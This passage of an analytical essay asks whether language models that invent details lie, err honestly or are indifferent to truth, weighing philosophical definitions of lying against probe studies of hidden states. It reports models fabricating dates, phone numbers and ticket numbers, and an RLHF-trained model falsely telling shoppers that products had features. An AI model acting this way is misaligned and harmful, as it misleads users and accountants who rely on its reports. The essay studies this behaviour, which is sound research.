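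The philosopher Arnold Isenberg defined a lie as a statement made by someone "who does not believe it" with the intention that someone else will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely accepted definition, but then restates it with the stronger condition that the speaker believes the statement is false. The difference matters here because a speaker can lack belief in a statement without believing it is false. For example, someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed believes neither that it came up heads nor that it came up tails.

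Thomas Carson also accepts a weaker condition, that the speaker thinks the statement is probably false or, in an alternative wording, simply doesn't believe it. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who assert something without qualification while being agnostic about it are lying. That describes Lena well. It also comes close to the fourth line of the argument, although having no grounds for a statement is not quite the same as not believing it. For example, a gambler can be sincerely convinced, without any grounds, that his number is about to come up.

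Marsili objects that "does not believe it" may be too broad. It counts people as liars when they are merely uncertain, or when they never considered whether what they were saying was true. Some philosophers would put the second group in a separate category. Requiring the speaker to think the statement "probably false" needs a threshold, and any threshold is arbitrary. If 75% confidence that a statement is false makes it a lie, it is hard to see why 70% or 60% should not.

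Marsili's own condition requires the speaker to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Insincerity then comes in degrees. A politician who announces that a country has weapons of mass destruction is plainly lying if certain that it has none, but the case is less clear if the politician is only inclined to doubt it.

Another philosopher, Krauss, argued that this condition lets some culpable speakers off. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and asserts it to a listener whose credence is 0.5, and the listener's credence rises to 0.8. By the speaker's own lights, the listener was almost exactly right before and is now overconfident. Krauss therefore proposed that an assertion is a lie only if the speaker expects it to leave a trusting listener with a less accurate credence. If the speaker's credence is s and the listener's moves from a to b, a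 common way to measure the damage is:

damage = (b − s)² − (a − s)²

In Krauss's example this comes to about 0.08, and any positive number means that the speaker expects the listener to end up worse off.

Marsili replies in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* with a case where the damage is zero. Kermit is certain that there are cookies in the jar, but he tells Elmo that there are none, knowing that Elmo is already sure there are none. Elmo's credence doesn't change, yet Kermit has clearly lied. Marsili thinks that intuitions about a credence of 0.51 are too weak to decide between definitions, but still uses Krauss's measure to assess how blameworthy a lie is as an attempt to deceive. It seems right for the expense form too that whether an invented entry is a lie is a separate question from how much damage it does.

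Some stricter definitions require the speaker to know that the statement is false. Omar could lie under such a definition, but Lena couldn't. Carson's main definitions don't require this knowledge, but they do require the statement to be false, a condition he is willing to drop. Under them, Lena's entry wouldn't be a lie if the date turned out to be correct. But according to Marsili, studies find that ordinary speakers count insincere statements as lies even when they turn out true. A story by Jean-Paul Sartre contains such a statement. A prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

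### Four entries on the expense form

These definitions give different verdicts depending on which detail is missing. Suppose that the assistant fills in four fields without comment:

- **Date.** The purchase could have taken place on any of the 31 days in March, and the assistant writes "14 March".
- **Currency.** The receipt shows only a number, but the restaurant's address makes euros 95% likely, and the assistant writes "EUR".
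- **Traveller.** Either of two colleagues could have paid, with equal probability, and the assistant picks one.
- **Return ticket number.** The employee came home in a friend's car, the assistant registers that there was no return ticket, and it writes "48213" anyway.

The table shows whether each entry meets the condition for insincerity in each definition. It leaves aside whether the assistant intended to deceive anyone.

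| Entry | Credence that it is true | Believes it false (traditional) | Does not believe it true (Isenberg, Carson) | Thinks it more likely false than true (Marsili) | Expects the listener to end up less accurate (Krauss) | Knows it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3% | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Currency | 95% | No | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Traveller | 50% | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
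| Return ticket | None | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

The date is the best case for the charge of lying. The one doubt under the traditional condition is whether being 97% sure that the date is wrong counts as believing that it's wrong. If it does, the assistant must believe that each of the 31 possible dates is wrong, while also believing that the purchase happened on one of them. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, and many conclude from it that high confidence isn't always belief. Marsili's condition avoids the problem because it only compares two credences.

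The currency matters most for interpreting the probe experiments. A probe might well output "unanswerable" here too, because the receipt doesn't state the currency, yet the assistant has good reason to think its answer is right. A model can register that a detail is missing and still be confident in its guess. To show that a model was insincere, researchers would need to measure its confidence in the answer it gave, as well as whether it registered that the detail was missing.

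Whether the traveller entry is a lie depends on the definition. The assistant doesn't believe that the colleague it named was the one who paid, which is enough for Isenberg and Shiffrin, but it also doesn't think the name is more likely wrong than right, as Marsili's condition requires. Krauss's measure of expected damage can be used to compare the entries. If the accountant starts with a credence of 1/31 in the date and 0.5 in each of the other two entries, and raises all three to 0.9 on reading the form, the expected damage is about 0.75 for the date and 0.16 for the traveller. For the currency it is about −0.20, because the accountant ends up better informed.

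The ticket number is the oddest case. One view in the philosophy of language is that a statement about something that doesn't exist is neither true nor false. The encyclopedia's example is a childless beggar who says that all his children need medical attention. If he thinks his statement is neither true nor false, he doesn't believe it is false, so under the traditional definition he isn't lying, even if he is trying to deceive. By the same reasoning, the assistant wouldn't be lying when it answers "48213", although inventing a number for a ticket that never existed seems worse than guessing a date.

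There are two ways to avoid this. One is to treat such statements as false, as Bertrand Russell did, so that the entry meets every condition in the table. The other is to consider what the entry presupposes. Marsili notes that, intuitively, people can lie through a presupposition, as when someone asks "Did you know that Romualda is pregnant?" about a woman who isn't. Similarly, "48213" presupposes that there was a return ticket, and the assistant registers that there was none.

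### Lying without an intention to deceive

Under the traditional definition, even the invented date is a lie only if the assistant intended the accountant to believe it, and there is little evidence that it did. Shi and colleagues count deception as strategic only when there is evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output for this reason. A probe that detects a missing date provides none of this evidence. Neither does the case of the model that invented a phone number against its own written conclusion, because its reasoning contained no plan to mislead the user.

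Many philosophers now think that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. In one of Carson's two best-known examples, a student who cheated tells a dean that he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him, but the dean punishes only those who confess. In the other, a witness testifies falsely because he fears the defendant, though the evidence is so strong that he expects nobody to believe him. Both seem to be lying, even though neither is trying to change anyone's mind. Jennifer Lackey is among those who defend the intention requirement. She argues that such speakers still intend to conceal information, which she counts as being deceptive. But Marsili reports growing agreement that the requirement should be dropped.

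A definition of lying that drops the intent to deceive needs another condition, or it would count the false statements in jokes and novels as lies. Carson's condition is that the speaker warrants the statement, which means guaranteeing, openly or implicitly, that it is true. In one version of his definition, the speaker must intend to give this guarantee. In another, it is enough that the context supplies the guarantee and the speaker doesn't believe she is speaking without one. The second version suits the case against the assistant much better. A company relies on expense forms when it pays out money, so an entry on the form comes with a guarantee whether or not the assistant intended to give one.

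Don Fallis instead defined lying by the norms of conversation. In his 2009 definition, you lie if you state something you believe is false while believing that the norm against doing so is in effect. Researchers could test an AI model for this second belief by comparing its responses to someone who wants invented dates on a specimen form for a training course and someone who submits a real receipt and doesn't want invented dates. If the model's hidden states or reasoning distinguished these situations, and it invented a date in both, that would be some evidence that it registered the norm and broke it.

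Fallis later revised the definition to account for sarcasm. When Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man, he says something he believes is false while the norm is in effect, but he means the crowd to understand the opposite. The revised definition requires the speaker to intend either to break the norm or to communicate something false. It no longer counts Antony as lying, but it again requires an intention that nobody has shown the assistant to have.

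The guarantee may also be weaker when a speaker has no way to decline. One objection to Carson's witness example is that a person speaking under threat of death isn't making a genuine assertion. A model told to output only an integer faces a much milder constraint, but its answer arguably still carries a weaker guarantee than a freely chosen one would, because anyone who wrote that instruction should know that it rules out the reply "there is no image". This defence doesn't apply to the assistant, whose form permits a blank.

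Carson's broadest definition makes the charge easiest to prove, but the charge still depends on belief. A petrol pump with a faulty meter displays a false amount, which law and custom guarantee to the customer. Because the pump has no beliefs, it doesn't believe that the amount is right, and it doesn't believe that it is speaking without a guarantee. Yet nobody thinks the pump is lying. The condition "does not believe it true" only makes sense for a speaker that can have beliefs, so even a definition that doesn't require intent to deceive leaves open whether the model can lie.

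### Whether the falsehood is only implied

A defender of the assistant can accept all of this and reply that it merely misled the accountant about its grounds for the date. The entry suggests that the date came from the receipt, but the form doesn't state the source, and many philosophers hold that a speaker lies only about what they explicitly say. Marsili gives the example of a student who tells the dean that a professor was sober at yesterday's lecture, in order to suggest that he usually isn't. The professor was sober, so the student misled the dean without lying. The taxonomy by Shi and colleagues includes this kind of fault under attribution and provenance, where they list failing to disclose that a model generated information instead of retrieving it.

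The reply is correct about the currency. The assistant believes the amount is in euros, and the only false impression it gives is that the receipt shows this, so "misleading" is the right word.

Calling the answer misleading rather than a lie doesn't work for the date. The student believes what he says about yesterday's lecture, whereas the assistant gives its stated date a 3% chance of being right. Ordinary liars also give a false impression of their own minds. According to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, the falsehood a liar normally tries to get across is that he believes what he is saying, and he rarely states this outright. If leaving this unstated were enough to turn a lie into a misleading remark, there would be hardly any lies.

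The line between lying and misleading is also less firm than the reply assumes. Marsili cites a growing number of experiments in which ordinary people's use of "lie" didn't closely follow the division between what a speaker says and what they imply. Some linguists count at least some false implications as lies. An expense form's wording can also settle the matter, since many forms end with a declaration that every entry agrees with the attached receipts. If the assistant ticks that box, it explicitly states its grounds, so even "EUR" comes with a statement that the assistant registers as false.

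## The case that the model is making an honest error

Suppose Lena notices in the morning that the receipt has no date. In the afternoon she fills in the form from habit and types "14 March", the date from the previous form, thinking she is copying it from the receipt. She still has the information that the date is missing, and would say so if a colleague asked, but it doesn't come to mind as she types, so nobody would call this a lie.

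On the honest-error view, a model that answers "14 March" when the date is missing may simply have failed to use information it had, which is how many human mistakes happen. A probe can show that the hidden state contains the information that the date is missing, but not that the process that produced the answer used it. A liar, by contrast, says something that conflicts with what she believes at the time.

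On this view, the probe's output also may not be what the model believes, so the answer may not depart from its beliefs. Lying seems to require a fairly settled belief, and models may not have one. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment where a model's stated confidence better predicted whether it would later give its answer or abstain than whether the answer was correct. The probabilities of its words tracked correctness instead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that whatever beliefs a model has change easily with context.

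### Information that is present but unused

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind on a simple task. The prompt gives one label the value "apple", continues with filler text, gives a second label the value "banana", and after more filler asks for the value of the first label. Small models often answer with the wrong word even though the right one is in the prompt. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right word in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. Guessing among the roughly 50 possible words would succeed 2% of the time.

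Karim and colleagues measure the failure with mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the correct value, Y is the model's answer and H is its hidden state. The ratio is 1 if the answer reflects everything the hidden state contains about the correct value, and close to 0 if the hidden state contains the value but the answer reflects almost none of that information. With 50 equally likely words, a hidden state that fully identifies the right one carries about 5.6 bits. An answer that is always wrong carries almost none, because it rules out only one word.

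The comparison with 2% makes the probe look more impressive than it is. The prompt contains only two values, so a probe trained on the model's errors could do well by picking the value the model is not about to output. The result shows that "apple" is still in the hidden state, but not that anything there marks it as the right answer.

A second experiment is better evidence of an honest error. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got all 400 questions wrong. When the researchers restated the correct pairing near the question, the model got 399 right. A model that was concealing the answer would have no obvious reason to stop when reminded of it. The tasks are artificial, though, and the researchers don't claim that the same mechanism explains failures with real documents.

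Models can also fail to produce facts they learned in training. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and collected about 1,000 answers to each question. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. A probe on the hidden states ranked answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative average of 40%, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

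In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that models can contain information they don't express, but it looks more like having a name on the tip of one's tongue than lying. The probe picked out the right answer only after the researchers had supplied it, just as people often recognise a name they could not recall.

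### When probes and answers disagree

Since at least 2023, researchers have disputed whether such gaps amount to lying. Several had found that probes judged facts more accurately than the models' own answers did, and some described the models as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreements between probes and answers one by one. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which predate chat assistants, but its way of sorting the disagreements is still useful.

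Researchers have compared two ways of getting an answer from a language model. A query measures the probability that the model gives to each possible reply. A probe uses the model's hidden state for the question together with one reply to estimate whether that reply is correct. In their example, the question is "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

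Liu, Casper and colleagues then divided each method's probability for the correct answer into thirds, and named the main kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** one method is confident and right on questions where the other is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confident and right, while the model is confident and wrong.

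The Sting example belongs in the last group. The researchers kept the quotation marks because they thought such a disagreement was necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

Disagreements of the "deception" kind were rare in two of the three datasets tested, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) and SciQ (science exam questions). In both, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of true and false statements written by volunteers and paid workers online, had a significant number of these disagreements, and the probes also made many errors there.

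Even the CREAK result may have little to do with deception. The models' answers were right 50.4% and 51.1% of the time, while the probes were right 71.0% and 63.5% of the time. Model accuracy so close to chance suggests that the prompt failed to get the models to judge the statements at all. The researchers used one prompt format throughout and thought a better one would likely change the results, especially on CREAK.

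Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A well-calibrated method is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas the models' answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95% and the probe gives the right one 55%, the probe is counted as correct, but this shows at most that the model was overconfident, not that it contradicted a firm belief.

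The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its replies became more accurate than the original model's probes by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though they were 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Averaging the probe's predictions with the model's often helped. On SciQ, it raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the model's answers. Averaging shouldn't have helped if the probe read what the model really believed and the answers only distorted it.

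### Recalling something is different from getting it right

A probe might also detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", they call this an associated error, because the model is drawing on a real association between two names that often occur together. They call it an unassociated error when the model completes the same sentence about the unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", since it has nothing to draw on.

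They sorted the errors by blocking the model from passing information from the person's name to the point where it predicts the answer, then measuring how much its probabilities for the next word changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3-8B. The AUROC is for the best of three probes at separating each kind of error from correct answers. The last column comes from two further experiments, in which they trained the model to refuse questions that had led to one kind of error and then tested it on new questions of that kind.

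| Answer | Number | Best probe's AUROC | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | – | – |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 0.93 | 82% |

The probability that the model assigned to its own answer detected associated errors no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49), but it detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular.

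The answer "Chicago" is a good candidate for an honest error, since little in the hidden state distinguishes it from a correct answer. In Anthropic's study, a familiar name switched off the model's "can't answer" features, and the mistaken paper title it gave seems to be a similar case. The 33% refusal rate suggests that training a model to be honest about such errors would have little internal signal to use.

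The contrast is partly built into the method. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much the answer depended on the subject, so hidden states would be expected to reflect that dependence. They acknowledge this for the flow of information from the subject's name, but they found the same pattern when they altered the hidden states directly. Their cutoff, the average for correct answers, is also somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must fall below it.

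The result supports the honest-error view less when the model has nothing to recall, because the probe then distinguishes the error from a correct answer very well. Cheang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't recalling anything, and a model that recalls nothing need not represent its answer as false. But an invented date on an expense form looks more like this case ("Portland") than like "Chicago".

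### Whether hidden states hold a better verdict than the output

One reason to suspect concealment would be that a model's hidden states indicate whether an answer is correct better than its output does. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Correctness Is a Direction* that models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their outputs use. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 48% to 80%.

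The comparison may have been unfair, because the 48% may underestimate what the model could express in its output. The baseline scored each option separately, by the probability the model assigned to its wording, so an awkwardly worded correct answer could lose to a fluent wrong one. The model might have done better if it had been given all the options together and only had to choose a letter.

When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among a model's freely written answers, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. The directions for different tests were mostly close to perpendicular, so there was no single internal marker of correctness.

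The largest gains, of 38 to 52 percentage points, were on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. They came from a direction based on fifty of those questions, so it could pick up the cautious style of TruthfulQA's correct answers as well as their truth.

Other recent comparisons find that hidden states often add less than they seem to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, for ordinary generated answers, ten simple features of the visible text did as well as probes or better. The probe did better in a more tightly controlled test, where a model had to judge the final position of an ant moving on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe found almost nothing. So a model can sometimes have information that its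 output doesn't reflect, but only when it has computed at least part of the answer.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, studied errors closer to fabrication. They asked two models for the catalogue codes of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and counted a response as wrong if it included a nonexistent code. They first predicted errors from the prompt, the response, the probabilities of its words and the agreement between repeated responses. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.004, but there was little room for improvement, since the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC for Llama by 0.039.

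These comparisons give only limited support to the idea that the model makes a judgment only a probe can detect, but they don't show that the model is being open with its user. An accountant sees "14 March" and not the probability that the model gave to "14", so the model's probabilities could reveal its uncertainty to a researcher and still give the accountant no hint of it.

### No separate mode for making things up

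If models knowingly invented answers, one might expect their hidden states to be distinctive when they did so. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found no concentrated feature for fabrication in Qwen3-1.7B. When the model fabricated, it seemed to be answering in its normal way but without the fact.

Refusals had a distinctive pattern in the model's hidden state. Before the reply began, a probe of that state predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier using only features of the question. The hidden state added 3 points or less when the task was to predict whether an answer would be correct.

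Kazei then pushed the hidden state towards refusal. Most fabricated answers now began like a refusal, typically with "As...", but only about a third continued as real refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced the same proportion of real refusals. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens rather than represent a judgment that the model lacks the answer. In the original test, all 147 refusals were for questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model may have been reacting to recent dates more than to its own lack of knowledge.

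The models in this study have at most 4 billion parameters, and the result varied between them. With a strong enough push, Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of the refusals it began. A larger model might have a more general representation of its own ignorance. Also, failing to find a feature doesn't prove that none exists.

### Whether a liar needs something to gain

Another way to separate lies from errors is to ask whether the model had an incentive to mislead. On this approach, a hallucination is an unintentional falsehood, and a lie is a falsehood the model knowingly produces to achieve some further objective. For example, a model playing a salesperson might hide a product's defect to close a sale. The assistant filling in an expense form has no apparent objective that the accountant's false belief about 14 March would serve.

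Some definitions of deception include a similar requirement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the model considers false. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent, but the output must reliably produce a false belief, lead the listener to act on it, and bring the model an actual or potential benefit. Under that definition, an error that happens to benefit the model once is not deception.

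A model's hidden states provide some evidence that its mistakes differ from lies. The hidden states behind its true answers are generally closer to those behind its ordinary mistakes than to those behind lies it was instructed to tell. But the states behind those lies will also reflect the instruction itself, and the states behind an unprompted lie might be quite different.

The incentive test is too strict as a definition of lying. People sometimes lie out of habit, with nothing to gain, and Carson's witness lies without hoping to convince anyone. An incentive is therefore better treated as evidence of lying than as part of its definition. It is also unclear what counts as an incentive for a model. If training rewarded complete forms, a defender of the lying view could say that the assistant had a reason to fill in the date. A defender of the honest-error view can reply that a past reward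 can create a habit without giving the model a goal, just as a pupil praised for never leaving a blank may go on filling them in without thinking.

### Why a missing detail may be different

Defenders of the lying view can accept most of these results and reply that they concern the wrong kind of case. Liu, Casper and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues studied factual errors. To register that Obama was not born in Chicago, a model needs to have learned where he was born, or at least that the association is misleading. Registering that a receipt has no date is much easier, because everything the model needs is on the receipt.

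*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. In what it calls contextual cases, the conversation is enough to establish that belief, so there is no need to infer it from the model's hidden states. For example, if a user pastes in a receipt with no date and the assistant replies that the receipt is dated 14 March, the transcript alone shows the falsehood.

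This helps less with the bare entry. The receipt shows that it isn't dated 14 March, but the purchase could still have taken place that day. The transcript shows at most that the assistant had no grounds for the date. Models can also fail to use information that is easy to observe. In the task with "apple" and "banana", the right word was in the prompt, and the models still failed to report it.

The effect of prompts is also ambiguous. The hint that greatly reduced fabrication in the 2023 experiments allowed the models to decline, but it also served as a reminder that the answer might be missing, which should reduce fabrication if the cause is an honest oversight.

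An experiment could test whether the assistant invents dates through oversight. Just before the assistant fills in the date field, researchers could insert a plain summary of the receipt, "amount: 42.50; date: none", without mentioning that the field may stay blank. If the assistant stopped inventing dates, it had probably failed to use what it had read. If it kept inventing them, the oversight explanation would be much weaker.

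The model that invented a phone number comes close to this second outcome. Its written reasoning had just concluded that it should ask the user for the number, so a reminder could not have put the information any closer to the answer. Defenders of the honest-error view can say that the model failed to use its own conclusion, as it might fail to use anything else in its context. But if they say this no matter how clearly and recently a model has stated that it lacks the information, it is hard to see what evidence could ever show that a model had lied.

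## The case that the model is indifferent to the truth

Suppose instead that Lena remembers that the receipt has no date, and writes "14 March" because she wants to hand in a complete form and go home. She doesn't particularly want the accountant to believe the date, and any other that got the form accepted would have worked just as well. She hasn't made a mistake, but "liar" doesn't quite describe her either.

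The same could be true of the assistant. On this view, its hidden states register the gap, but the gap doesn't govern what it writes, and it fills in a date because date fields usually contain dates. That would explain why a hint in the prompt changed the models' answers so much in the 2023 experiments while the probes' scores hardly moved. It fits less well with the same study's erasure test. Removing the signal made the model fabricate more, so the signal apparently had some effect.

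### Liars and bullshitters

Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit* (2005) that a liar has to think she knows the truth, because she wants to steer people away from it. Omar can lie about the date because he has some information about it from his leave record. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without considering whether it is true, and he hides this indifference from his audience. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who declares that God guided the Founding Fathers. The speaker wants the crowd to think he is a patriot, not to change their view of American history.

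Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is still a fake because of how it was made. So the assistant's entry would be no better if the purchase did happen on 14 March. Frankfurt also retells a story about Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. She did know that she felt bad, but on Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected because she claimed something more specific without caring whether it was accurate. Similarly, the assistant would have known enough to write "March" on the expense form, but not "14 March".

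Another approach defines bullshit by what the speaker believes. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes it as making a claim while believing neither the claim nor its negation, and notes that the paper's formal model, which sorts statements into honest and dishonest, cannot represent this. The traveller entry is a clearer case by that definition than the date, because the entry is a toss-up between two colleagues, while the assistant would think the date very probably wrong.

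Frankfurt at first treated lying and bullshitting as separate, but according to Stokke and Fallis's *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (2025), he later accepted that they overlap. An advertiser who writes whatever sells is bullshitting, and if he knows the claim is false, he is also lying. Evidence that a model is indifferent to the truth therefore wouldn't rule out that it is lying.

Stokke and Fallis tentatively propose that a speaker is indifferent to the truth of what she says if she would say it, for the same reason, whether she believed it true or false. For example, Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella and tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year. She thinks this is false, but she would have said it to make the sale even if she thought it was true. Jerry, by contrast, is an ordinary liar when he invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation. If he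 really had been having dinner with her, he would have said so because it was true. This test suits language models because researchers can change the text a model has been given and see whether its answer changes.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses another distinction that the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater drew in 2024. A speaker produces "hard" bullshit when he intends to mislead the audience about his motives, and "soft" bullshit when he is merely indifferent to the truth, without that intention.

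It is easy, perhaps too easy, to show that a language model is guilty of the soft kind. If the model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, but neither does the petrol pump with the faulty meter. The charge is interesting only if it concerns whether the truth affects the answer when the model has access to it. The hard kind requires the assistant to intend to present a guess as a record, and there is as little evidence of that as of an intention to deceive the accountant about the date.

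DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes the indifference to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. DeVilling argues that people prefer confident and complete answers, so the model learns to make a good impression. He calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". In one example, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to the current time, it apologised and agreed.

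DeVilling adds that a model with well-calibrated confidence can still mislead its readers by stating every answer without hedging. The essay goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. People who compare answers notice some errors, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that an image was missing. The essay includes no experiment to measure the effect, but Liang and colleagues ran one.

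### A shop assistant trained to please

In a test by Liang and colleagues, a language model helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper sees only the prices, while the model has a list of each product's features. The shopper asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. The list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave the feature as "not specified". A second language model classified what the first model had told the shopper about that feature.

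The researchers ran the test on Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often it told the shopper that the product had the feature.

| What the model's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

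The older Llama-2-7B changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features. In one scenario, a shopper wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the list didn't specify whether the cheapest one had it. Before RLHF, the model pointed this out. Afterwards, it told the shopper that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

This comes close to the test that Stokke and Fallis proposed, because the request stays the same and only the facts change. After RLHF, the model failed to claim the feature in 2.2%, 15.5% and 32.1% of scenarios in the three versions, respectively. Even if no scenario had more than one of these failures, they would affect only 49.8% of scenarios, so in at least half the model claimed the feature whatever its list showed, much as Louise would have talked about rain in any case.

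The facts still had some influence. The model claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't. Liang and colleagues measured how closely the claims followed the list on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found a drop from 0.575 to 0.269. They describe the model's behaviour after RLHF as "largely indifferent", which seems fair, though omitting "largely" would overstate the finding.

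They also conclude that RLHF increased false assurance more when the truth was unknown than when it was unfavourable. Whether this holds depends on the measure. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold for unspecified features and 16-fold for missing ones, but the rate of such claims rose fourfold for unspecified features and almost sixfold for missing ones. The two measures differ because the model was already more willing to make claims about unspecified features before RLHF.

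One result fits indifference less well. RLHF also increased paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, by 57.8%. For example, the model recommended a vacuum cleaner that "may" meet the shopper's need for a special filter and praised its price, without mentioning that the list didn't specify the filter. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no reason to prefer a careful half-truth to a simple falsehood. But shoppers may just like how such replies sound, in which case RLHF would favour them even if the model had no aim of concealing anything. Paltering is also hard to define. In a separate set of scenarios, human judges' agreement about it was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

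The shop is an extreme case, because the training rewarded satisfaction and the shopper could not check the claims before buying. Commercial developers reward other things too. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can make a model's claims depend much less on the facts, even when the facts are in the prompt.

### The Bullshit Index

A model might make false claims because training has confused it about the facts. To separate confusion from indifference, Liang and colleagues compared the model's claims with its credences instead of with the truth. They asked the model whether a product had a feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered choices, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its credence. The Bullshit Index measures how little the claims depend on these credences:

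BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the model's average credence in the statements it claimed were true, m₀ is its average credence in those it claimed were false, s is the standard deviation of all the credences, q is the share of "yes" claims, and r is the correlation between credences and claims. If r is close to 1, the claims match the credences. If it is close to −1, the claims systematically contradict the credences, as a liar's would. The index is near 0 in both cases, and near 1 when the claims are almost uncorrelated with the credences.

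Suppose a model has credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four statements, so s is about 0.35. The table shows the index for four patterns of claims.

| Claims | m₁ | m₀ | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No, no, yes, yes | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.50 | None | Undefined | Undefined |

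The last row shows a serious weakness in the index. A salesperson who says yes to everything is clearly bullshitting, but the index can't be calculated because there are no "no" claims to compare. As training pushes a model towards that pattern, its score depends more and more on the few times it still says no.

On the original shopping scenarios, the index was 0.285 higher after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues take this to mean that the model's view of the facts had changed little, but it had become less committed to reporting that view.

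They also report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a second set of scenarios, in which an assistant promotes a product or service. These figures are harder to interpret because the calculation used only scenarios where the prompt mentioned a flaw, so the right answer was always that the flaw existed. If a model's credences are all close to 1, their correlation with its claims can be low simply because the credences vary so little.

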